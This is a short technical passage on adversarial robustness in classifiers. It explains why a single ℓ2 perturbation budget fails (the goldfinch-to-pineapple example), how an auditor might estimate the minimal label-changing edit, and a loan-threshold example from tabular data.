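An input can also be changed more in some directions than in others before its true class changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was barely visible. No single ℓ2 budget works for both changes, because a classifier that keeps its label for all changes up to length 19 would still label the pineapple a goldfinch, and a smaller budget would not cover all the noise. Tramèr and colleagues also prove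 that constructing a distance that always matches the true classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

An auditor can still estimate ε*(x) for a sample of inputs by asking people to edit each one until its correct label changes. This can only overestimate ε*(x), because a smaller edit might exist. The auditor can then cap each Δ(x) at that estimate before averaging, and report separately how often Δ(x) exceeds it.

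In tabular data, the right distance may be very small. Suppose people with an income of at least €40,000 repay their loans and others don't. The right distance for an applicant who earns €39,900 is €100. A model with a threshold of €45,000 would put her €5,100 from approval, which makes its refusal harder to overturn, but would also wrongly refuse everyone who earns between €40,000 and €45,000.
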